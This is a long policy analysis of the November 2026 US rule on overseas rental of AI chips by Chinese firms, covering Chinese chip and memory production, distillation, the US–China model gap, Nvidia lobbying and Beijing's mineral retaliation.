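The bankers' caution makes sense because the rule affects both the chips and the customer. Nvidia suspended some orders from Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to three people who spoke to the Financial Times. Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that one of them called the suspension a stopgap until Washington explained how to get a licence, and said that American-owned operators appeared to be exempt. A cloud executive complained to the newspaper that nobody knew how to apply while the 90 days were running out. BIS published guidance on 1 December, which may ease the problem.

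Some chip sellers have gone further than the law requires. The rule's threshold leaves room for small Chinese customers, but Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* describes a CNBC report that sellers have told cloud companies they cannot buy any chips if they rent even a small part of their capacity to Chinese customers. A cloud company would be foolish to risk its entire supply for one small Chinese customer. For now, this caution probably makes the restriction tighter than BIS intended, and it could loosen once sellers understand what the rule allows.

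Rental prices offer evidence of the rule's effect that doesn't depend on accounts of particular deals. Leon reports that the price of renting a B300 has fallen by about 7% in a month, as Asian cloud companies offer American customers the chips they had meant for Chinese ones. Other things affect rental prices, and part of that month came before the rule. If the figure is right, though, operators are finding other customers at only a small discount. Before the rule, one Singapore company had told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. If operators can replace Chinese customers at little loss, they have less reason to evade the rule or lobby against it.

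### Delays that probably have other causes

Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is the most prominent model whose delay people have linked to the rule. It was due in November, but Reuters reported on 26 November that it was behind schedule. According to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, one source said the new restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

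The rule could lengthen this delay but probably didn't start it. A developer planning to release a model in November would normally have finished most of the training by the time the rule took effect, and could keep using existing rented chips until February. Triolo also told Lin that Zhipu has been working with Huawei on its chips, while Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres.

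American companies' action against distillation is another possible cause, and its timing fits better. In September Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI has also reported stopping an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and it linked some of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that the improvements in Kimi K3 came from distillation.

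Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, explained to Lin how to separate the two effects. Developers build a model's basic abilities in pre-training, which takes enormous computing power, then refine it in post-training, where the outputs of a better model are especially useful. Losing access to those outputs therefore slows updates to existing models fairly soon, while losing rented chips mainly delays the next flagship model, which needs a new pre-training run. By this reasoning, late updates in the winter of 2026 are weak evidence of the data-centre rule's effect, and late flagship models in the second half of 2027 would be much stronger evidence.

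Shortages affecting Chinese users also began before the November limits. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3 in July, and apologised in October for limiting use of its successor. DeepSeek has restricted the length of documents its chatbot will read since mid-November, but people familiar with the company told the Wall Street Journal that it was moving computing power to training. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said a lack of chips had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year.

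Renting had become harder before the rule, partly because of Nvidia. The company had told cloud providers that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The requirement applied only to new contracts.

DayOne decided to end its contracts with a Megaspeed subsidiary that rented 18 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia. It began contacting its lenders about this on 24 November, immediately after Washington put Megaspeed and its units on the trade blacklist, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. The blacklisting gave DayOne a reason to end the contracts even without the rule on renting.

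### Companies that build applications

The rule has barely affected Chinese companies that add AI to their products. Jia Zijian, founder of the education company Inspired AI, told AFP that few such companies train their own models, and that the ones that train models don't need very powerful chips. The investor Bob Chen was much more pessimistic about developers, describing the rule and the measures against distillation together as a short-term "total lockdown" in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

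Both can be right, because the rule may seriously delay Moonshot and still do little damage to the Chinese economy for some time. A company that marks homework with an existing Chinese model can keep using it even if the model's developer cannot train a better one. The company would have a problem only if the developer ran short of chips to answer its requests, or if a foreign competitor got access to a much better model.

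### What would count as failure by late 2027

The rule's first real test comes after 17 February 2027, when data centres need licences for their existing Chinese customers. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that large cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of the computing power for five to seven years. If BIS licenses most of those contracts, or doesn't act against operators that continue without licences, the rule will at best have slowed the growth of renting. Refusals would be weak evidence that the rule limits Chinese access if the same customers then rented as many chips in Virginia, or through European companies with no obvious Chinese owner. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese companies were already looking into such arrangements, but expected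 to have trouble finding large enough clusters.

Johor is the obvious place to check whether Chinese companies are still renting computing power. Between January and October 2026, data centres whose tenants are probably Chinese added computing power equivalent to about 700,000 H100 chips in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. Similar growth for the same tenants in 2027 would mean the rule had failed. New buildings alone would not show that, since an American company might be using them.

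Moonshot relies heavily on overseas chips, so its release dates will help show whether the limits are working. A person familiar with the company told Lin that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas access. If Moonshot keeps releasing a major model every six months, either it still has access to overseas chips despite the rule or it has found other chips.

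DePue's method could help tell which by looking for signs of Blackwell chips in models that developers began training after February. Finding them would not prove that renting had continued, because China also has large clusters of smuggled Blackwells. Prices in China would also help. Before the rule, a rack of B300s that cost about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold there for $2.8 million. If the rule cuts off renting, more buyers should compete for smuggled chips and the price should stay high. A sharp fall would suggest that chips had become easier to get.

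Developers could also keep to their schedules by training on domestic chips. The rule would then have stopped the renting without causing much delay. Chan calls the performance of models trained entirely on such chips "the real benchmark going forward", and Triolo expects 2027 to be a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

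## How fast Chinese developers can replace what they lose

A Chinese developer that loses its rented Nvidia chips can switch to domestic ones, find methods that need less computing power, or train on the outputs of American models. Domestic chips cannot replace the rented ones quickly. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice what IFP expects all of China's chipmakers to produce in 2026. Hindustan Times reports that Huawei's planned output already falls far short of demand.

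### What SMIC can make without the best machines

SMIC cannot buy ASML's EUV machines, so it makes its most advanced chips with older lithography machines. These use light of a longer wavelength, which cannot draw the finest lines in one exposure, so SMIC splits a pattern across several exposures and lines them up. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, which raises the cost and lowers the yield (the share of chips that work).

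According to the Asia Society essay, SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process is 40 to 50% more expensive than TSMC's and has a third of the yield. If the 40 to 50% refers to the cost of processing a wafer, the disc of silicon that holds the chips, then each working chip costs 4.2 to 4.5 times as much as TSMC's. If it already accounts for the chips that fail, each working chip costs only 40 to 50% more, which a subsidy could easily cover.

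It is also unclear how much SMIC makes at 5 nanometres. In May, the newsletter article *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) described its 5-nanometre production as a pilot and said that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity during the year. In July, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) described a teardown of a Huawei phone processor. SMIC had packed the transistors more densely than before, but the process was still in the 7-nanometre class and the chip was much less efficient than foreign ones.

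Huawei is trying to make up some of the difference through design. It says a technique called LogicFolding raised transistor density by 53.5% in its latest phone processors, according to *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. Huawei has yet to show that the technique works in AI chips, which are much larger.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected SMIC's capacity for advanced chips to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Their SemiAnalysis report, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, attributes the growth to continued access to foreign chipmaking tools. Tighter controls such as the MATCH Act could reduce that access.

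Many customers want SMIC's 7nm wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) argues that this capacity limits Chinese AI chips more immediately than design skill does. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising its prices. SMIC's production is also slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer start to completion, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. If SMIC started extra wafers in January 2027, developers would get the chips around September.

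### Huawei's and Alibaba's next chips

Huawei designed one version of its Ascend 950 chip, the 950PR, mainly for the first stage of inference, when a model reads the user's prompt, and the other, the 950DT, for training and for writing the reply. *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026) gives the 950PR's speed as 1,784 trillion 4-bit operations a second. Its 8-bit speed is roughly half that, or about 45% of an H100's, which fits Epoch AI's judgement that the Ascend 950 delivers about half an H100's performance. The 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, both somewhat higher than the H100's, so it should do better at inference than its processing speed suggests.

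In September 2026 Huawei moved the launch of its next chip, the 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that each new generation should roughly double the computing power of the one before. Starting from half an H100, that gives:

| Huawei series | Planned release | Approximate processing power, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
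| Ascend 950 | 2026 | 0.5 |
| Ascend 960 | 2027 | 1 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 2 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 4 |

If Huawei keeps to its plans, it would match the H100 five years after Nvidia released it. In 2029 it would pass the B300, a 2025 chip that does 8-bit calculations about 2.5 times as fast as the H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, even on that schedule.

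Alibaba's Zhenwu V900, due in the first quarter of 2027, is harder to judge. The company calls it the most powerful AI chip in China and claims three times the performance of its predecessor. Alibaba has disclosed that the chip has 216 gigabytes of memory, but Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* reports that the company has not published the chip's speed in operations per second, memory bandwidth, power consumption or foundry.

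Alibaba is already a large supplier, with more than 560,000 Zhenwu chips shipped by May 2026. But if SMIC makes the V900, Alibaba will compete with Huawei for the same wafers, and China's total chip supply will grow by less than the two companies' plans suggest. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said global supply chain shortages were limiting how fast the company could expand its computing power. Huawei has shelved plans to sell Ascend chips worldwide because demand in China is so high.

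### What linking more chips costs

Training and running a large model consist mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers. Software can split the tables among many chips, which work in parallel and then exchange results. Two slow chips can therefore replace one that is twice as fast, if they don't lose too much time waiting for results from each other. According to IEEE ComSoc, Huawei executive Eric Xu conceded that a single one of Huawei's Ascend chips could not match Nvidia's, but claimed that Huawei's linked systems were the most powerful in the world.

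Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. Geopolitical Monitor estimates that each 910C has about 40% of the performance of an Nvidia H100, and that an H100 has 45 to 61% of the performance of Nvidia's newer B200. A 910C is therefore equivalent to 0.18 to 0.24 of a B200, and the whole system to 69 to 94 B200s. Nvidia's comparable system has 72. Huawei's system matches it, and perhaps beats it, by using more than five times as many chips.

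Those chips use more electricity for the same work. Suppose a chip has a quarter of a rival's speed and draws half as much power. Four of them would do the rival's work on twice the electricity. According to Geopolitical Monitor, Beijing can tolerate this because it cares more about having domestic computing power than about efficiency. China's ample electricity supply also makes the extra consumption easier to accept than it would be in Europe.

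Reliability is a bigger problem for training because the chips in a training run work in step, so one failure can stop all of them until the operator restarts from the last saved copy. Suppose, again using invented figures, that each chip fails once in five years on average and that each time one fails, the run loses 20 minutes to repeated work and restarting.

| Chips in the run | Average time between failures | Time lost |
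|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.4 hours | 8% |
| 50,000 | 53 minutes | 38% |

Operators can reduce the loss by saving training progress more often and keeping spare chips ready, but a developer that needs five times as many chips still has five times as many failures to manage. Huawei's systems will soon link up to 100,000 chips, according to The Straits Times, but linking that many does not show that they can train a model together for months.

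Linking also makes a shortage of chips worse, since replacing one B200 takes four to six 910Cs.

### Why memory may run out first

High-bandwidth memory is much harder to make than ordinary memory because the manufacturer has to stack several thin chips and connect them vertically. One bad layer or connection can ruin the whole stack. If each layer in a 12-layer stack has a 97% chance of being good, about 70% of stacks will work. If that chance falls to 89%, only about 25% will.

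Those results are close to the actual difference between SK Hynix and CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report from October 2026, cites two unnamed people who put CXMT's yield for HBM3E at 20 to 30% and SK Hynix's at around 70%. One of them said CXMT's product performed more like the previous generation in tests. HBM3E is the type that brings the industry most of its revenue, but SK Hynix and Samsung have since moved on to HBM4.

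Patel and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that memory had replaced SMIC's capacity as the main limit on Huawei's output. SemiAnalysis estimated, according to The Decoder, that CXMT would make about two million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. IFP's calculation was similar.

SMIC could probably supply far more processors than that. If a wafer holds 80 Ascend-sized dies, 30% of them work and each finished chip needs two, then 10,000 wafers a month, a sixth of SMIC's expected advanced capacity in 2026, would be enough for about 1.4 million chips a year. CXMT's estimated memory production would be enough for about a fifth of those chips. The calculation is rough because SMIC's yield on these dies is not public, but the yield would have to be very low for processors to be scarcer than memory.

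Other evidence suggests a severe memory shortage. Chinese chipmakers have been buying foreign memory through unofficial channels, sometimes at several times the normal price. Huawei, Cambricon and two other companies raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50%, according to The Standard. In November, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, published by Tom's Hardware, found that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume.

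Even so, Huawei is aiming for 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in 2026. It designs the memory for these chips itself but does not say who makes it. The 950PR's memory may be easier to produce than the 950DT's because it transfers less than half as much data per second. Alternatively, CXMT could be making more memory than outsiders think.

CXMT expects to begin limited production of HBM3E by the end of 2026 and to expand in 2027. It is building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package the memory, and a much larger factory nearby that will include production lines for it. Better yields would help as much as new factories, since raising the yield from 25% to 70% would nearly triple output from the same wafers. The Tribune's *Chinas CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers* puts the company three to five years behind the market leaders and quotes Neil Shah of Counterpoint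 Research, who calls its capability "unproven at scale".

CXMT also has a financial reason to expand production of high-bandwidth memory slowly. Most of its high-bandwidth stacks fail, and making them uses wafers that could go to ordinary memory, which earned it a gross margin of about 85% in the first half of 2026. Beijing may have to compensate CXMT for the lost profit or order it to accept lower profits.

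### Training on Huawei's chips

Chinese chips are already good enough to run leading models. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the software it uses to serve its V4.1-Flash model on the Ascend 950. DeepSeek said the system was already handling heavy traffic and that each chip earned 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. These are DeepSeek's own figures, but a company with paying users would quickly notice if the chips didn't work.

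Training is more demanding than serving users. If one chip fails while a model is serving users, a few people may have to repeat a question, but a fault during training can stop thousands of chips or corrupt the model without anyone noticing. According to Geopolitical Monitor, Huawei's past problems included unreliable compilers (the programs that translate code for the chip), errors in basic software and slow connections between groups of chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train an earlier model on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's. In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training.

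The Shenzhen government said that a team led by Huawei had used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that the team adjusted all of the parameters, which is harder than adjusting a small subset. But this was only a partial success, because post-training starts from a finished model and needs far less computing power than building one. Huawei also says that DeepSeek used its chips for part of the training of V4-Flash, a lighter model, but doesn't say how much.

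Training DeepSeek's next flagship, V5, on Huawei chips would be a much bigger step. In November TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper report of this plan, and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, placed the work in 2027. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that training had already started. Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026) cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek would begin training on Huawei's 950DT chip at the end of 2026. These accounts would be compatible if DeepSeek is running smaller trials before the main run, which is possible.

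Huawei and DeepSeek have worked on the earlier weaknesses. Huawei engineers are based in DeepSeek's offices, and DeepSeek is advising on the design of future chips. In September the companies released software that speeds up calculation on the Ascend 950 and communication between the chips. It keeps the commands of DeepSeek's existing tools, so developers have less to rewrite, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. Exame cautions that DeepSeek measured some of the results on a hand-tuned experimental system, and that tests of single components do not prove the chips can train a complete model.

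DeepSeek may soon have enough chips for a large training run. It plans to install at least 160,000 950DT chips, equivalent to roughly 80,000 H100s, at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. At 40% of their rated speed, they could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, 25 times the level at which the Treasury forbids Americans to invest in a Chinese AI company. But DeepSeek wants the data centre for serving its models, and using chips there for training would leave fewer for users.

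People familiar with the project told the Journal that a strong DeepSeek V5 trained mainly on Ascend chips would show that Chinese hardware can support large-scale training at the frontier. That would weaken the argument that China needs Nvidia's chips for its best models, but it would not show that China can make enough Ascend chips for Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba to do the same. To judge the result, outsiders would also need to know how many chips DeepSeek used, how long the run took and how much of the work ran on Nvidia hardware.

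Alibaba is attempting something similar. According to The Straits Times, Wu has said that the company is training its next generation of Qwen models on its own chips.

### Doing more with less

Developers can also reduce the computing power a model needs. Many large models now use a "mixture of experts", which divides the model into sections and uses only a few of them for each word. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters that used 100 billion for each word would do about a sixteenth of the arithmetic needed to use them all.

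This saves processing but not memory, because the whole model still has to be held in memory. At 8 bits, 1.6 trillion parameters take up 1,600 gigabytes, which would require at least twelve 950DTs. Storing them at 4 bits would halve that, usually with some loss of accuracy. Efficiency therefore helps China less with memory than with processing power.

American developers can use the same methods, many of which DeepSeek publishes. A follower benefits more than the leader only if it adopts methods the leader has not needed or noticed, and only until the leader copies them.

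In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many thousands of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Its model learns how the stronger one solves problems, and the developer doesn't have to repeat the experiments that produced that ability. Distillation takes little computing power because the amount needed for training is roughly proportional to the amount of text. Pre-training a model on 15 trillion words and word fragments takes about 1,500 times as much computing power as training it on 10 billion from another model.

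Distillation cannot replace pre-training, because the student model must already be capable. It narrows the gap mainly because the leading developer has already paid for the research. It is a poor way to overtake that developer, because the student learns to match the leader's answers. American developers can also distil their own largest models into cheaper ones, with full access to the reasoning they hide from customers and no risk of having their accounts closed.

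Anthropic and OpenAI have disrupted some of this distillation, but they can count only the accounts they close, so their announcements do not show how much continues. A developer can also keep using answers it has already collected. Those answers lose value as newer models appear, so blocking distillation should slow Chinese developers gradually.

### Why the gap between models is so small

Anyone can download open-weight models, and the strongest of them are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best models overall since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute puts the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Both estimates are close to the six and a half months that IFP reports. The gap is this small even though the United States has sixteen times as much computing power for training.

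A small gap in models is possible because countries do not put all their computing power into one model. American companies divide theirs among several leading developers, thousands of experiments and many versions of each model. Suppose an American developer's largest run uses 10% of what its country could devote to training, and a Chinese developer's uses 50%. The gap between the two runs is then:

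16 × 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 3.2

If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result each year, a developer working six months behind needs 71% as much as the leader did. That reduces the gap from a factor of 3.2 to about 2.3. Distillation and knowing which approaches worked for the leader could account for the rest. The shares are invented, but they show that a follower can stay close with a small fraction of the leader's resources.

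The published lags may also understate the real gap. They are based on models that outsiders can test, and American companies withhold some of their most capable systems, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Chinese developers may tune their models to do well on public tests.

Opponents of the controls can fairly say that withholding a lot of computing power from China has given the United States a lead of only a few months. A delay that short may be of little use if the purpose is to stop China from building a model with a particular dangerous capability. Supporters can reply that there might be no lead without the controls, and that Chinese developers kept up partly by renting Nvidia chips and distilling American models, both of which have only recently become harder.

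If computing power matters as much as supporters think, the gap should widen during 2027 as Chinese developers lose rented chips and access to American outputs. Kyle Chan told Lin he expects this in the near term, though he thinks the move to domestic hardware could eventually make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. If the gap stayed at four to seven months through 2027 despite effective enforcement, that would be strong evidence for the sceptics.

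### When domestic supply might meet demand

The earliest dates come from the manufacturers. Huawei expects developers to use its systems widely for training in 2027, and CXMT plans to expand its memory production that year. Neither would end the shortage. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, expects a severe capacity crunch in 2027 that will last until the middle or second half of 2028, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. He thinks the supply of AI memory may then roughly match demand, while computing chips could remain scarce. If he is right, memory will stop being the tightest limit and SMIC's own capacity may replace it. SMIC benefits from a long shortage because it sells that capacity, but Zhao also sees customers' orders before almost anyone else.

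Catching up with American supply would take longer than meeting Chinese demand. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and thinks China's growing memory production will not be enough for it to catch up by 2030. Even if Huawei started at 4% and tripled its output of computing power every year while Nvidia only doubled its own, Huawei would not draw level until about 2034.

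## Whether restrictions survive lobbying and retaliation

Huawei is so far behind that American controls could hold Chinese developers back for years if Washington kept them in force, but it has often failed to do so.

### Why the H20 ban lasted three months

The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 by requiring a licence, and in July it assured Nvidia that sales could resume. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the reversal followed intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, including meetings at the White House and in Beijing. AMD also got permission to resume sales of its chip for the Chinese market.

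The H20 did not change between April and July, so a new assessment of what it could do is unlikely to explain the reversal. Lobbying and the trade war are both possible explanations. In April, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, which threatened American manufacturers' supply of magnets. When H20 sales resumed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of a deal over those magnets. Huang and Beijing were both pressing for looser controls, so it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

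The administration then announced that it would take 15% of the revenue from these sales. The fee does not reduce the military risk that justified the ban. It also showed Nvidia and Beijing that the administration would trade an exception for something else it wanted.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to China, this time for a 25% share. Around the same time, Nvidia defeated the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on AI chips ahead of buyers in China. According to Eastland, Nvidia led the lobbying to remove the act from the annual defence bill, with White House support. Senator Jim Banks, who championed the act, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Nvidia has a strong reason to keep lobbying, since it recently took in $2.4 billion from China in one quarter, a rate of $5 million in less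 than five hours.

The January 2026 H200 rule includes a weaker version of the same idea, a certification about American orders that gives American customers no right to buy first.

### When Beijing turns the chips away

Beijing then blocked the chips that Washington had just approved for sale. According to Jordamøn, Chinese customs agents received instructions in January 2026 to stop H200 imports. Companies could not obey both governments, because the American licences required buyers to keep the chips in China, while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad.

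ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, an arrangement that would have suited Beijing. BIS returned all the applications without acting on them. The chips would have supplied almost as much computing power as Chinese companies now rent abroad.

Chinese developers had ordered more than two million H200s by January, but their government overruled them, so Beijing's block does not show that they could do without the chip. The government wanted to protect demand for domestic chips, and Shanghai and other cities had begun to require state-owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese suppliers. Beijing may also have hoped for a better offer. In a Fox News interview in November 2026, reported in HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump suggested that the United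 States could allow sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years.

If Washington wants to constrain Chinese AI developers, it matters little which government blocks chip sales, because the shortage is the same. But if Beijing won't let the chips in, Washington cannot use them to win concessions or make China dependent on them.

Beijing's block may have helped the American controls last. A licence that leads to few sales is worth little to Nvidia, which has told investors to expect no revenue from China. If Beijing reopened its market, Nvidia would have more to gain from lobbying.

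### How China retaliates

China retaliates mainly by restricting exports of minerals that other countries cannot easily get elsewhere. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony. Manufacturers use gallium, germanium and antimony in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment.

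Beijing banned exports of all three minerals to the United States in December 2024, in retaliation for the Biden administration's wider chip controls. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) describes the notice's two clauses. One banned exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military applications, to American military users. The other contained the general ban on the three minerals. China added rare-earth controls in April 2025 and widened them in October.

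Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed a truce. China suspended some of its controls for a year. From 10 November 2025, the United States suspended a six-week-old BIS rule that had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. This is the clearest case of retaliation undoing an American export control. But the retaliation did not undo the main limits on AI chips, and Trump approved H200 sales more than a month after the meeting.

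| Chinese control | Imposed | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | Apparently in force |
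| Wider rare-earth controls | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Unlike the American chip rules, China's rare-earth controls are a good example of coercion. Beijing can demand something specific, such as the suspension of a rule, and restore supply once the demand is met. It also keeps some pressure on during the truce. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reports that rare-earth shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025.

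### What Beijing has done since the November rule

The American rule on overseas data centres, announced on 16 November 2026, gave Beijing a reason to resume the mineral bans. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion".

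A week later Beijing extended the suspension of the minerals ban by two months. It could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire, as Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* notes. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including 20% on China. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry responded by asking for talks and reserving the right to act.

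Beijing is holding back partly because it expects more from Trump than from the rest of his government. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says Chinese officials attribute the latest controls to divisions within the administration. She also says renewed rare-earth controls would end the truce. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told Bloomberg that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, but still had "many options".

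Beijing can influence Washington with a threat it has not carried out. Such a threat may have delayed the data-centre rule, but it did not stop it. American media had reported that Trump was putting off tougher chip limits. On 16 November, shortly before he left for a summit with Xi in Shenzhen, reporters asked him about disagreements in his administration over how hard to press Beijing. He said he did not think "you want to insult China just before you get there". His administration announced the rule that same day, and it took effect on the day the two leaders met.

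Chinese retaliation could still affect how strictly BIS applies the rule. Both of China's suspensions of its bans expire in January 2027, shortly before the 17 February deadline for overseas data centres to get licences. BIS will therefore have to decide on those licences while Beijing decides whether to resume the bans. Washington could make a concession by granting licences generously, without withdrawing the rule.

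### Why the rules tightened in November

ChinaTalk says specialists had spent a year calling for a rule on rented chips. The week before it appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delays in restricting exports of some Nvidia chips to China.

The immediate cause seems to have been a scandal at Nvidia. Huang resigned that same week after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed. News reports have linked her to Chinese intelligence. Huang denies giving her sensitive company information and says he does not believe she was a spy, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

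Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The Republicans' midterm defeat had also helped those who wanted tougher controls. Officials could hardly have drafted such a detailed rule from scratch in a few days, so the scandal more likely removed an obstacle to a policy that parts of the government already favoured.

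Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November after 11 days away. He told senators that Trump had called him twice in that time. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, also report that Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. Huang confirmed at the hearing that he had donated $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. Few companies affected by a regulation have such access to the president, though this does not show that Huang's donation bought a change in policy.

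Nvidia has much less influence in Congress than it had a year ago. In November 2025, Huang said his company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he insisted that Nvidia had never knowingly taken part. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, promised to stop such sales. In his opening statement, Scott described senators of both parties as "of one mind" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

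### Who pays for the controls

In the quarter to October, Nvidia's revenue from China was $2.4 billion, about 2% of its total, and came from chips less advanced than the H200. McGuire reports that China provided 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If China still provided that share and Nvidia's sales elsewhere were unchanged, China would be spending $28 billion to $38 billion a quarter on Nvidia's products. Nvidia could therefore be losing at most $26 billion to $35 billion a quarter. The real loss is probably far smaller, because other customers have bought many of those chips.

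About 20% of ASML's revenue this year comes from China, ten times Nvidia's present share. ASML could therefore lose a larger share of its revenue under the MATCH Act, which would tighten limits on chipmaking tools, than Nvidia would now lose under a complete ban on chip sales to China. American politicians can vote for the act more easily because they do not answer to ASML's workers. But enforcing it will require either the Dutch government's help or the use of American powers over a company in an allied country.

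The November rule has also disrupted business at TSMC and Samsung. TSMC is halting some orders from Chinese designers for chips at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). That mostly leaves those designers with the much older 28- and 40-nanometre processes. TSMC has said only that it will comply with the rules where they apply.

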